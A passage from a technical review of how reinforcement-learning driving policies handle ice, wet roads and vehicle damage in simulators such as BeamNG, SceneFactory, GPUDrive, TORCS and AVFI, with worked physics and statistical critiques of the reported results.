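They report that AR-CADPG followed the track more steadily than AR-RDPG and recovered better from disturbances, but they don't give error figures or the number of runs or failures. They did not include the baselines in this comparison. The test does show that the networks can run in real time on a small computer and, after some training on real drives, can steer a physical car around a track with poor markings and some oil.

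The oil test shows very little about ice, because the study gives neither the friction of the oil nor the speed of the car. A car of any size that takes a curve of 1 m radius at 0.5 m/s needs a friction coefficient of only 0.03, less than ice provides. At 2 m/s, the same curve needs 0.41. The oil could therefore have been a severe test or no test at all. A patch may also affect only one or two wheels while the others keep their grip, whereas on an icy road all four can slide at once. And if the extra training included the oil, the policies had already been trained on the hazard.

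## Ice patches on a race track in BeamNG

The snow policies in CARLA were trained and tested in the same simulator. With more detailed physics, training this way can become too slow, because reinforcement learning often needs many millions of steps. In May 2026, Xunjiang Gu and colleagues presented a method called Sim2Sim2Sim to address this. It records driving in a detailed simulator called BeamNG, fits a fast model to the recorded motion, and trains the policy in that model. The trained policy is then tested in BeamNG.

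### The cost of detailed physics

BeamNG assigns each surface a "ground model". According to BeamNG's *Ground Models (groundmodels.json)*, this contains one friction coefficient for a tire that grips and another, usually lower, for a tire that slides. A designer can make part of a track icy by giving its terrain a material that refers to a ground model with low coefficients. Friction changes gradually as a tire starts to slide. BeamNG's *Physics Materials* describes a setting, the Stribeck velocity, that determines how fast the tire must slide before its friction approaches the lower value.

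In the documentation's example for wet asphalt, the two coefficients are 0.75 and 0.55. If the tire model doesn't change these values, the stopping formula gives a stopping distance from 16 m/s of 17 m for a car that brakes just short of sliding, and up to 24 m for a car with locked wheels. A policy that brakes or steers too hard therefore loses some grip.

BeamNG's level of detail makes training slow. Gu and colleagues got about 2 training steps per second out of it, compared with about 6,000 in the learned copy. A run of 150 million steps took about 7 hours in the learned copy and would have taken almost two and a half years in BeamNG. They tried to train a policy directly in BeamNG with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed to converge within a comparable budget. Matching the learned copy's speed would take about 3,000 instances of BeamNG running at once.

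The copy runs inside GPUDrive in place of the kinematic bicycle model. GPUDrive's speed of over a million steps per second is for simulation alone. For complete training, including network updates, *GPUDrive* reports 30 million steps per hour on consumer hardware, or about 8,300 per second. The learned car model therefore does not seem to slow training much, although the hardware may differ.

### Four models of the same car

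Gu and colleagues recorded eight hours of driving in BeamNG, some on asphalt and some on a mix of asphalt and ice. They then fitted models that predict the car's next state from its current state and the command. Hugging Face's *Sim2Sim2Sim Checkpoints*, the page from which others can download the trained networks, lists four kinds:

- The bicycle model, which serves as the baseline.
- The Deep Dynamics Model (DDM), which combines a neural network with equations of motion. In models of this family the network estimates physical coefficients, such as those of the tires, and the equations turn them into motion.
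- A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which learns the whole motion from the data without any equations.
- A physics-based model with a learned correction, called DyTR.

The correction comes from Miao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Learning towards High-fidelity Vehicle Dynamics Modeling with Transformer*. A physics model first predicts the next state ŝ, and a network then predicts the error of that prediction, δ̂. The corrected state is

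s′ = ŝ + δ̂

If the car slides sideways at 0.42 m/s and the physics model predicts 0.30, the network only has to supply the missing 0.12. Miao and colleagues argue that this is easier than learning the whole motion because the errors are small and vary less across driving conditions. In their tests, which used another detailed simulator as the reference, the correction reduced the errors of a simple physics model by 92.3% on one dataset and 59.9% on a second. The second was evidently harder because it included maneuvers and a vehicle mass that were absent from training.

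On ice the errors are not small. If the physics model expects 8 m/s² of braking and the road allows only 1 m/s², the correction has to cancel most of the prediction. Gu and colleagues therefore also give the correction network a label c for the surface, either asphalt or ice:

s′ = f(s, a) + g(s, a, c)

Here f is the DDM and g is the correction. One version of the Transformer received the same label. The simulator uses this label to choose which physics to apply, and the policy doesn't automatically receive it.

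### Training inside a learned simulator

The policies were trained with PPO on recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's dataset. In the mixed condition, the surface switched at random between asphalt and ice, so a car might enter a turn with full grip and lose it halfway through. The policies had no memory. Their observations included the car's forward velocity, sideways velocity and rate of turning.

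The sideways velocity matters a great deal. A car traveling at 16 m/s while pointing 10 degrees away from its direction of motion moves forward at 15.8 m/s and sideways at 2.8 m/s, but its total speed doesn't show this difference. When Gu and colleagues replaced the three measurements with total speed alone, the average distance from the planned path on dry asphalt rose from 0.09 to 0.50 m for the policy trained in the Transformer model, from 0.09 to 0.26 m for the one trained in the bicycle model, and only to 0.10 m for the one trained in the DDM.

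One known problem with training in a learned simulator is that small prediction errors compound, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes this problem for walking robots. If a model overestimates cornering acceleration by 0.1 m/s², the predicted car is 5 cm off after one second and 5 m off after ten. Even the best model in Sim2Sim2Sim was off by about 20 cm after 10 steps.

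The second problem is that training can also reinforce maneuvers that work only because of the simulator's errors. If a learned model underestimates the slide after a sudden flick of the steering wheel, the policy may well learn to flick the wheel.

Li and colleagues deal with compounding errors by training the model on its own predictions. It receives 32 past steps, predicts the next 8 one after another, and learns from the error over all 8. They also keep collecting new data in the original environment, so the model learns from the situations the improving policy gets into. Gu and colleagues mention repeated recording like this as a possible improvement to their method.

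### Seven ice patches

The test track was a 2.765 km BeamNG version of the Putnam Park Road Course. The policies had to follow the fastest lap in a set of recorded race car drives. On dry asphalt, every policy completed the track. Without training the policies further, Gu and colleagues then placed seven patches of ice on the track and measured how far each policy drove before the car spun. The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten runs. None of these policies received a surface label.

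| Dynamics model used in training | Surfaces in training | Track covered | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Asphalt | 29.6 ± 26.1% | 21° |
| DDM with correction | Asphalt | 40.4 ± 22.3% | 12° |
| DDM with correction | Asphalt and ice | 83.4 ± 15.4% | 11° |
| Transformer | Asphalt | 19.0 ± 18.5% | 18° |
| Transformer | Asphalt and ice | 58.7 ± 12.7% | 4° |

Ice was an unmodeled disturbance for the policies trained only on asphalt. Training on ice about doubled the distance driven with the corrected DDM, from 1.1 to 2.3 km, and about tripled it with the Transformer, from 0.5 to 1.6 km. These gains are too large to be due to chance among the ten runs, with 95% intervals of about 25 to 61 percentage points for the corrected DDM and about 25 to 55 for the Transformer. Without ice in training, the correction raised the average from 29.6% to 40.4%, a difference of about one standard error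 that could easily be due to chance.

The intervals cover only the variation between drives, not between training seeds. Zhu and colleagues found in their own simulator that the effects of low friction varied more between training seeds than between training regimes. Both models gained around 40 points, so ice practice very likely helped, but the exact figures are unreliable.

Distance is also a slightly awkward measure, because a spin ends the run. If a policy always spins on the third patch, nobody learns whether it could have crossed the last four, and the score depends on where the difficult patch is. Starting the car shortly before each patch would give seven results and show whether the remaining failures come from one bad corner or from ice in general.

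It is also unclear how close 83.4% is to the best possible result. The planned path comes from a fast lap on a dry track. If the ice test kept the same target speeds, a patch in a tight corner could be impossible to cross without slowing down well beforehand, and a policy that cannot detect the ice ahead has no particular reason to slow down. Testing a skilled driver or an optimal controller on the same seven patches would help show what result is achievable.

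BeamNG supplied both the training recordings and the final test, so the results show that a policy trained in a learned copy of the simulator can still work in the simulator itself. They don't show how the policy would drive on a real frozen road. BeamNG provides the car's exact sideways velocity, which a real car would usually have to estimate.

### Icy turns in GPUDrive

Gu and colleagues also ran a test in GPUDrive, using turns from another Waymo dataset, with ice from three seconds into the drive onward. Training with ice helped much less here. It raised the Transformer's success rate from 27.5% to 39.0% and the corrected DDM's from 18.0% to 19.5%. All four percentages are consistent with a set of 200 turns, in which case the DDM's gain would be three turns.

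Gu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the physics equations in the DDM, which restrict how far the correction can change the car's response. Training on this model's ice would then do little to change how the policy drives. This explanation is at best incomplete, because the same model and the same kind of practice produced the largest gain on the BeamNG track.

The errors suggest another reason for the low success rates. With the corrected DDM and ice practice, the car was on average only 0.52 m to the side of its path but ended about 12 m from where it should have been. Most of that gap is probably along the road rather than across it, so the car may have stayed roughly on its route but finished in the wrong place because it could not brake or accelerate as planned. In BeamNG, a car that falls behind schedule can still cover the whole track, so the two tests may measure different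 skills.

The success rates also can't be used to rank the two models, because each policy drove in the dynamics model it had trained in. The Transformer's 39.0% and the corrected DDM's 19.5% were measured on different simulations of ice. The policies all faced the same physics only in BeamNG.

### The most accurate model did not train the best policy

The Transformer predicted the car's motion best on held-out recordings of asphalt driving, followed by the DDM and then the bicycle model. The policy trained in the Transformer also had the highest success rate on dry roads in GPUDrive, at 94.4% compared with about 92% for the other two. However, its collision rate was already a warning sign, at 1.7% of scenes compared with 0.5% for the policy trained in the DDM.

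The order changed when the policies drove in BeamNG. All three stayed within about 0.09 m of the planned path on average, but the one trained in the Transformer model, the most accurate of the three models, steered far less smoothly. It scored 3.37 on a measure of how much the steering command changes from step to step, against 1.79 for the policy trained in the bicycle model, the crudest, and 0.73 for the one trained in the DDM.

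Gu and colleagues suggest that training can exploit more errors in a very flexible model. The Transformer has no equations to rule out impossible motion, so it can predict almost anything in situations that are rare in the recordings. The jerky steering fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues had already found, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that better one-step predictions did not always come with better control. The model is trained to predict well on average, but control depends on good predictions in the states the policy visits. Suppose one model is off by 2 cm everywhere, and another is off by 1 cm in 95% of states but by 15 cm near the limit of grip. The second has a lower average error, 1.7 cm, but is worse for learning to handle a skid. Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some training data more weight when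 fitting the model. Wei, Lambert and colleagues survey several later families of solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The evidence from Sim2Sim2Sim is clearer for asphalt than for ice. The published accuracy ranking covers only asphalt driving and omits the corrected DDM, in which the policy that drove farthest on the icy track was trained. With asphalt-only training, the plain DDM and the Transformer reached 29.6% and 19.0% on ice, a difference well within the noise of ten runs. When training included ice, the Transformer had the lower heading error, at 4° against 11°, although its policy spun earlier.

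### Why the surface label did harm

Gu and colleagues tested whether a policy drives better when it knows it is on ice by adding the true surface label to its observations, again with training on both surfaces. With the corrected DDM, adding the label reduced the distance driven from 83.4% of the track to 28.8%. The policy that had never practiced on ice drove 40.4%, so the label appears to have removed the whole benefit of the practice.

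They attribute this to errors in the learned model. A policy with the label can learn a separate way of driving for ice and fit it closely to the model's version of ice. That way of driving is wrong when BeamNG's ice differs. A policy without the label has to react to the car's sideways velocity and rate of turning, which remain informative even if the model is inaccurate.

Suppose the copy allows a cornering acceleration of 2 m/s² on ice and BeamNG allows only 1.5 m/s². On a curve with a 50 m radius, the labeled policy can learn to drive at exactly 10 m/s, the limit in the copy. In BeamNG the limit is 8.7 m/s, so the car slides. The unlabeled policy can't tune its speed to the ice as precisely, so it may learn to keep a margin on every surface or to slow down at the first sign of a slide.

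Gu and colleagues describe the unlabeled policies as more conservative. The ice results include distance, heading and steering but not speed, so it's hard to check whether those policies simply drove more slowly. Steering was, if anything, slightly more active without the label.

The effect on distance was also much weaker for the Transformer. Its policy covered 53.5 ± 14.2% of the track with the label and 58.7 ± 12.7% without it, a gap smaller than one standard error. However, the label raised the heading error from 4° to 14°. The large drop in distance therefore appeared in only one of the two models, and may have come from a single unlucky training run.

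Extra information did not reliably help in Gran Turismo 7 either. Zhu and colleagues report that a policy with a preview of the friction ahead did not anticipate slippery stretches. But the BeamNG result is weak evidence against measuring friction ahead of the car, because a label for the current surface arrives only once the car is on the ice and does not give the friction coefficient.

Gu and colleagues' explanation would be easy to test. If the labeled policy relies too closely on the copy's ice, it should beat the unlabeled one on an icy track inside the copy and lose to it only in BeamNG. If it already loses inside the copy, the cause is more likely to lie in the training itself, and the next step would be to try several training seeds.

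## A slippery lane in simulated traffic

The car in the BeamNG test drove alone on the track. In traffic, a sliding car can hit other cars or force them to brake, so a realistic test needs many cars that share a road and react to one another. In 2026, largely the same group of researchers released two simulators that run many such roads in parallel and compute the forces on every car.

The first, *SceneFactory*, appeared in May and gives each simulated world a single friction value, which depends on the road surface and the depth of water on it. At 50 km/h, ordinary asphalt has a friction coefficient of 1.1 when dry and 0.86 with 0.5 mm of water. With 1 mm of water, the tires float and the coefficient is practically zero.

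The developers compared two policies on 64 unfamiliar road layouts with 624 cars. The friction-aware policy had trained with wet roads in 10% of its worlds and received the surface type and water depth as inputs. The friction-blind policy had trained only on dry asphalt, and its weather inputs always indicated a dry road.

| Road | Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Average peak braking demand |
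|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| Dry | Blind | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| Wet, μ = 0.86 | Aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| Wet, μ = 0.86 | Blind | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |
| Flooded, μ near 0 | Aware | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 m/s² |
| Flooded, μ near 0 | Blind | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 m/s² |

Braking demand is the deceleration a car would need to avoid hitting a neighbor it is closing in on. It equals v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. A demand of 27.8 m/s² is nearly three times gravity and more than any tire can deliver, so these peaks come from moments when two cars almost touch, such as when they close at 5 m/s with a gap of 0.45 m. On the wet road, the aware policy halved this demand, but it reached the goal no more often and avoided only two or three collisions.

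The weather inputs can't fully explain the aware policy's better results, because it also had a lower demand on the dry road. The policies differed in both their training and their inputs, and each was trained only once. The developers also describe the friction setup in two incompatible ways. In one, each world's friction value reaches the tires, and in the other it reaches only the policy's inputs. The collapse on the flooded road shows that the value reached the tires in that test, but the aware policy may have trained with rain that appeared in its inputs without affecting the tires.

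A separate experiment on dry roads shows that a simulator without tire forces can miss many of a policy's failures. A policy trained with the kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tire forces, reached its goal in 100% of cases under that model but in only 47.3% when the simulator computed tire forces. A policy trained with tire forces reached the goal in 99.5% of cases under the bicycle model, but 48.2% of its cars collided on the way.

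### Grip at each wheel

SceneFactory-3D followed in October 2026. A designer can lay discs or rectangles with any friction coefficient on the road, and the simulator looks up the coefficient under each wheel of a car 240 times per second. It computes each wheel's load from the suspension and applies the friction circle to each wheel separately, including the tires' grip factor of 1.05.

Looking up friction separately for each wheel matters when only one side of a car is on ice. Suppose a 1,400 kg car brakes fully with its right wheels at μ = 0.18 and its left wheels at μ = 1, and each wheel carries a quarter of the weight. Each left tire brakes with about 3,600 N and each right tire with 650 N. With the wheels 1.54 m apart, the difference turns the car toward the dry side with a moment of about 4,600 N·m. Cars merging from a slippery lane into a dry one pass through this state, which a single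 friction value per world can't reproduce.

Zhu and colleagues used scripted drives to check that every friction coefficient was applied to the wheels and changed the braking as intended. They did not compare the simulated car with a real one, and they describe the simulator as verified but not calibrated. The simulator also does not model anti-lock brakes or tire temperature. A passage rate at μ = 0.18 therefore applies only to this simulated car, and they warn that simulated safety measures are not evidence about real roads.

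### Changing only the road

The simulator's main use is the matched comparison, a pair of runs that share the traffic, the starting state and the policy and differ only in the hazard. The effect of the hazard is

Δ = M(q, π, p) − M(q, π, p₀)

where q is the traffic scenario, π the policy, p the slippery road, p₀ the dry one, and M an outcome such as the share of cars that get through. Only the starting conditions have to match. Once a car slides, the others react, and Δ includes their reactions.

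Matching removes much of the noise, because some traffic is difficult on any road. For outcomes A and B on the two roads,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

If the share of cars that get through has a standard deviation of 0.3 across worlds on each road, and the correlation between matched worlds is 0.8, the difference between the roads has a standard deviation of 0.19. With unrelated worlds it would be 0.42, so an unmatched experiment would need five times as many worlds for the same precision.

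This only works if the simulator can repeat a run. When Zhu and colleagues reran the same batch of worlds, at most 2 of 768 cars had a different outcome. When they changed the number of worlds in the batch, 70 to 112 cars had a different outcome at μ = 0.18, although the average passage rate moved by less than 3 percentage points. A single matched pair can therefore mislead, even though averages over many worlds are fairly reliable.

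Matching runs is harder in CARLA. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes five runs of one test that used the same traffic seed but produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. An experimenter who adds ice to one of two CARLA runs would have to repeat both several times before attributing such a gap to the ice.

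Policies that choose their actions at random add another source of noise. *CounterPlay* (2026) deals with this by restoring the same saved state and reusing each car's random numbers in every run. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by always using the mean of the policy's action distribution.

### The lane closure

Every world in the experiment is a straight road with two lanes, and the right lane closes at 150 m. One policy controls all 12 cars. Seven start in the open lane, and the other five follow a route that moves them out of the closing lane between 50 and 110 m. The slippery patch covers only the closing lane, from 40 to 180 m. A car gets through if its front bumper crosses a line at 170 m before the car hits another, leaves the road, enters the closed section or overturns. Each run lasts 66 s.

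The 21 road conditions are a flat dry road, eight friction levels from 0.70 down to 0.05, eight slopes from 4% uphill to 8% downhill, and four combinations of slope and low friction.

With the grip factor included, the stopping formula predicts that a car braking from 16 m/s needs about 104 m to stop at μ = 0.12 and 155 m at μ = 0.08, so it can stop within the 140 m patch only at μ = 0.12. In a scripted drive, the simulated car stopped after 98.9 m at μ = 0.12 and slid out of the patch at 7.1 m/s at μ = 0.08. The formula predicts an exit speed of about 5 m/s, but the measured deceleration suggests that the car started braking about 20 m into the patch.

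A car can avoid the closed section by stopping or by merging into the dry lane. If it moves 3.5 m sideways over the full 60 m, a smooth merging curve has a peak curvature of about 0.0056 per meter, which requires a sideways acceleration of 1.4 m/s² at 16 m/s. At μ = 0.18 the tires can supply 1.85 m/s², so a smooth driver can merge at that speed and still brake a little. At μ = 0.12 they can supply only 1.24 m/s², so the car has to slow to about 15 m/s first. Failures at μ = 0.18 are therefore largely due to how the policies drive in traffic.

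### Results for five kinds of driver

Zhu and colleagues trained policies under three regimes:

- The dry-road policies trained on flat roads with full grip.
- The mixed-road policies started as copies of the dry-road policies and continued training on roads with slopes and slippery stretches.
- The preview policies had the same continued training, and also received the friction and slope at six points from 0 to 40 m ahead.

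Each regime has four policies, trained by the same method with different random seeds. None of the policies has memory. In training, μ never fell below 0.2, slippery bands were at most 70 m long, and worlds had at most six cars, so the lane closure was unfamiliar in several ways.

The mixed-road and preview regimes differ only in the surface input, so comparing them separates the effect of that input from that of training, which *SceneFactory* had not done. Comparing the dry-road and mixed-road policies is less conclusive because the mixed-road policies also trained longer.

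Two classical planners, which use hand-written rules, serve as a reference. IDM-17 adjusts its speed to the gap ahead and steers along the route. PDM-Closed-17 forecasts several candidate plans and picks the one with the best score. The learned policies drove in 1,024 worlds per condition, but the classical planners drove only in the first 32 because PDM-Closed-17 needs about 30 s of computing time per world, roughly 70 times as much as a learned policy.

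| Driver | Passage on dry road | Loss at μ = 0.35 | Loss at μ = 0.18 | Loss at μ ≤ 0.08 | Average speed on dry road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-road policies | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 16.3 m/s |
| Mixed-road policies | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 14.9 m/s |
| Preview policies | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 14.8 m/s |
| IDM-17 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 11.6 m/s |
| PDM-Closed-17 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 11.3 m/s |

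Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract that passage fell by 18% at μ = 0.18. This matches the classical planners, which lost 18 and 19 percentage points, if the figure is read as points rather than as a relative drop. IDM-17's loss of 18 points from 68% is a relative drop of 26%. The learned policies' averages fell further, by 26 to 57 points. Zhu and colleagues also report a 29% increase in driving risk but don't name the measure in the abstract.

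The classical planners don't receive the friction coefficient, and PDM-Closed-17 forecasts with a kinematic model, so neither can plan for ice. Their main advantage is probably their lower speed. A car at 11.3 m/s needs less than half the stopping distance of one at 16.3 m/s. The slower learned policies also generally lost less. The rank correlation between speed and loss was 0.83 without the three seed-3 policies and 0.46 with them.

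These three policies, one from each regime, are a special case because even on the dry road, in nearly every world, one of their cars weaves at 27 to 33 m/s and overturns.

Slopes had little effect. The steepest descent reduces full braking by about 8%, whereas lowering μ to 0.25 reduces it by 74%. Seven of the twelve learned policies changed by at most about one percentage point on any slope. The largest loss was 15 points, for a preview policy whose collision rate on the steepest descent rose from 4.9% to 22.1%.

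### Training seeds mattered more than training

The averages hide very large differences between policies from the same regime. This table shows the approximate share of cars that got through on the dry road and then at μ = 0.18:

| Training seed | Dry-road | Mixed-road | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 → 0.08 | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.96 → 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.99 → 0.14 | 1.00 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.98 → 0.68 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
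| 3 | 0.28 → 0.07 | 0.53 → 0.08 | 0.48 → 0.08 |

The seed-2 dry-road policy had no training on slippery roads, yet it got more cars through than three of the four mixed-road policies. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an experiment with one policy per training regime could have ranked the regimes in any order. Of the 64 ways to pick one policy from each regime, fewer than half reproduce the order of the averages.

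The dry-road passage rates for seeds 0 to 2 do not show this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same pattern in many other fields, where models that differ only in their random seed score alike on ordinary tests but diverge under stress. Ordinary driving tests can also be sensitive to the seed. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) estimates that success in dense traffic varied by up to 42% across twelve training runs of the same model.

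Separate training runs can also produce nearly identical scores. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs of a driving planner scored about 94.5 on the NAVSIM benchmark and differed by less than 0.02 points. But NAVSIM scores planned paths in recorded scenes, so the planner never had to recover from a slide.

The uncertainty from training seeds is easy to calculate. With four seeds, the 95% interval for an average loss m is

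m ± 3.18 · s/√4

where s is the standard deviation between seeds. For the preview policies at μ = 0.18, this gives 0.26 ± 0.33, which includes zero. It would be wrong to conclude that ice may be harmless, because all twelve policies clearly lost passage across their 1,024 worlds. The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which fits these seeds badly. For the dry-road policies, the interval extends to a loss of about 1.14, more than all the cars.

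Simulating more worlds would barely help, since the choice of worlds already adds little uncertainty. More training runs are needed, though they take much more computation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs. By a standard approximation, detecting the 0.23 gap between the mixed-road and preview policies with 80% probability would take about 17 seeds per regime. This figure is rough because the spread used to calculate it was estimated from only four seeds.

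Training on slippery roads probably helped in familiar kinds of scenes. In an earlier test with a slippery band at μ = 0.25, cars failed in 8.5% of cases with the dry-road policies and in 2.5% with the mixed-road policies. At the lane closure, the share of cars getting through fell less with the mixed-road policy than with its dry-road parent for three of the four seeds. For seed 3 it fell more, but only because it started higher, and both policies ended with about 8% of cars through. All of these results come from one road layout and one network design, so they could differ at other closures.

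### The preview did not slow the cars

The preview policies lost the least on average, but most of their advantage comes from one seed. At μ = 0.18, the preview policy lost 72 fewer points than the mixed-road policy for seed 0, and 13, 1 and 5 fewer for the other three. At μ = 0.12, the preview policy did worse for two of the four seeds.

A driver who knows about ice ahead should slow down before reaching it, but none of the preview policies did. Across all twelve learned policies, speed 20 m before the patch changed by −0.2 to +1.3 m/s when the patch was slippery. The preview reached far enough for a car to brake in time, since a car at 16 m/s stops in 32 m when braking at 4 m/s², the most these policies can request. The preview policies could also use advance information, since they slowed by 1.0 to 2.4 m/s before the steepest descent, where slowing mattered much less.

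Zhu and colleagues tested this further in the earlier test scenes by changing the preview that the preview policies received without changing the road. Replacing the preview with values for a normal road lowered success by 1.6 to 3.8 points in three of the slippery conditions. Delaying the preview by 20 m had the same effect. A constant false value of μ = 0.3 was about as safe as the true values. The policies evidently responded to the preview, but only close to the patch. At its edge they accelerated less than they did with the normal-road values, but they still entered it about as fast as the mixed-road policies.

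The training may not have rewarded the policies enough for braking early. They earned reward for progress, and the slippery stretches in training were short and never extremely slippery. Later rewards were also discounted, so a crash 5 s away counted about 41% as much as an immediate one. Training with a longer horizon and longer icy stretches would test this explanation.

The preview did no clear harm, unlike the surface label in BeamNG. But the preview was exact. A real sensor would make errors and deliver its estimate late, and these policies relied on the preview only in the last few meters.

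### One rollover can fail twelve cars

The open lane was dry in every friction test, and at μ = 0.18 fewer than one in 200 of its cars touched the patch. Yet the share of open-lane cars that got through fell from 82–88% to 28–62%, depending on the regime. Collisions with sliding cars explain little of this drop, since they rose only from about 1% to 3–6%.

Most of the loss comes from a rule of the simulator. When any car overturns or leaves the simulated terrain, the whole world resets. Cars that had not yet crossed the line count as failures, even if they were driving normally. Statisticians call this censoring, because nobody observes what those cars would have done. At μ = 0.18, the outcomes for all cars were:

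| Regime | Got through | Failed on their own | Lost to a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-road | 24% | 12% | 64% |
| Mixed-road | 39% | 12% | 49% |
| Preview | 60% | 7% | 33% |

On the dry road, resets remove 12% to 17% of cars, almost entirely because of the seed-3 policies. The increase in resets on ice accounts for about four fifths of the drop in passage in every regime. If all the censored cars had gotten through, the drop would have been 9, 11 and 5 points instead of 57, 49 and 26. The true effect must be between these figures, because an overturned car would block or hit some of the others. Leaving overturned cars on the road as obstacles would give a better estimate.

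The simulated car may also roll over too easily. If its center of mass is at the origin of its coordinate system, the published dimensions put it about 0.72 m above the road. A car with wheels 1.54 m apart then tips at a sideways acceleration of

1.54/(2 × 0.72) ≈ 1.07 g

On the dry road, the car can corner at up to 1.05 g, which is almost enough to tip it, whereas an ordinary passenger car would usually slide first. The ice (μ = 0.18) allows only 0.19 g, so the cars probably overturned after sliding off the patch onto a surface with more grip. A lower center of mass could prevent many of the resets and much of the measured loss.

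Some policies seem to improve on the worst ice. The seed-0 dry-road policy, for example, lost 90 points at μ = 0.18 but only 82 at μ = 0.05. Zhu and colleagues attribute such reversals to fewer resets, since the cars in the closing lane did not drive any better.

### Why fewer collisions can be a bad sign

Both policies had their lowest collision rates, 1.0% or less, on *SceneFactory*'s flooded road. But only 8% of the cars there reached their goals, because the tires had almost no grip to move them. Collision rates alone would have made the flooded road look like the safest of the three.

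The lane closure has a similar problem, because a car that fails early has less time to collide. At μ = 0.12 and below, cars drove for an average of 16 to 25 s before failing or being cut off by a reset, down from about 53 s. If cars collided once per 500 s on a dry road and twice as often on ice, about 11% would collide in 53 s on the dry road, but only 8% would in 20 s on ice.

The opposite error can also occur, because the simulator starts a new episode after a reset and keeps logging. For the seed-0 dry-road policy at μ = 0.25, the collision rate is 33% over the full log but 8% over the first episode alone. Zhu and colleagues count only first episodes in their results.

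Near misses are also measured by time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. The share of cars that came within 1.5 s of a collision rose for all twelve learned policies at every friction level of 0.12 or below, even though the cars drove for less time. The fraction of driving time spent this close to a collision had already risen for all twelve at a friction level of 0.18. But a close approach doesn't have to end in failure. On the dry road, the seed-0 mixed-road policy brought 51% of its cars within 1.5 s of a collision and still got 98% of them through.

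It is a warning sign when a car needs to brake harder than its remaining grip allows. When Zhu and colleagues compared cars second by second, those that had shown this sign one to two seconds earlier were 11 to 30 times as likely to fail at μ = 0.12 or below. Comparing cars by whether they ever showed the sign can reverse the result, because a car has to survive for a while before it can show it. For the seed-2 mixed-road policy at μ = 0.08, 19% of the cars that ever showed the sign failed, compared with 58% of those that never did.

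## Vehicle damage and component faults

In a simulator, "damage" may mean a running count of impacts, a change in the shape of the car's body, or a fault that the tester introduces directly into a sensor, a computer or an actuator. A count of impacts need not affect how the car drives, so a policy with a high damage score may never have controlled a car that handles any differently from an undamaged one.

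### Damage as a score in TORCS

TORCS, the racing program on which MADRaS runs, adds to a car's damage count whenever the car hits a wall, with harder impacts adding more. In *Formula RL*, Remonda, Krebs and colleagues (2021) subtracted the damage from the reward in training and totalled it over the whole test phase as a score. Their main comparison of lap times includes only policies with no damage. On the twisty Aalborg track, the fastest of these took 67.17 s, about a second less than the best hand-written driver.

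The reward formula in the article has no damage term, so it is unclear how much a crash reduced the policy's reward. The total also doesn't show whether there was one hard crash or many light scrapes.

Remonda and colleagues do not say whether a damaged car also handles differently. An experimenter could find out by giving the same commands to an undamaged car and to one with a high damage count, then comparing their top speeds, stopping distances and cornering. The policies would have had little chance to learn about any difference, because the penalty discouraged hitting walls and an episode ended when the car left the track, moved backwards or made too little progress.

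### Bent bodies and flat tires in BeamNG

BeamNG, in which Gu and colleagues tested their policies on ice patches, builds a car from point masses called nodes and springs called beams. A beam with stiffness k, natural length L₀ and current length L exerts a force of about k(L − L₀) on its two nodes. A crash that overloads a beam permanently changes its length or breaks it. The wheels are attached to the same structure, so a crash can also change the direction they point.

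Suppose an impact leaves both front wheels pointing 1 degree to the left when the policy steers straight ahead. A car with 2.7 m between its axles then follows a circle with a radius of about 155 m. At 16 m/s, it is 0.8 m off its line after one second and 3.3 m off after two. A policy can correct this constant error by steering 1 degree to the right if it reacts before the car leaves the lane.

According to BeamNG's *Changelog* for its Python interface, users can read the position and mass of individual nodes and the car's center of gravity. An experimenter can therefore measure how badly a crash bent the car, which a damage count doesn't measure.

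The interface can also damage a car without a crash. Version 1.27 added a command that deflates a tire to simulate a blowout, and version 1.35 fixed a bug that made the command deflate all the tires instead of the chosen one. Blowout results from older versions may therefore involve four flat tires rather than one. This matters because a single flat tire drags on one side and pulls the car off course, while four affect both sides alike. PGTG's flat tire never pulls the car off course.

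### AVFI and faults inside the network

Fault injection lets a tester choose the broken component and the moment at which it breaks. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, presented a tool that does this in CARLA. It can inject four classes of fault:

- Data faults alter what the sensors report, for example by modifying the camera image.
- Hardware faults flip bits or hold them at one value, for example in a steering command on its way to the car.
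- Timing faults delay, drop or reorder messages between components.
- Machine learning faults add noise to the weights of the neural network.

The test policy was a neural network trained to imitate recorded driving rather than to earn rewards. Its inputs were images from a camera on the hood and measurements such as speed.

Jha and colleagues proposed four measures of resilience: the share of missions that the car completes in time, traffic violations per kilometer, accidents per kilometer, and the time between a fault and the first violation. The last measures how long the system has to notice the fault and correct for it. Like the collision rates on *SceneFactory*'s flooded road, the two per-kilometer rates can be interpreted only alongside the success rate.

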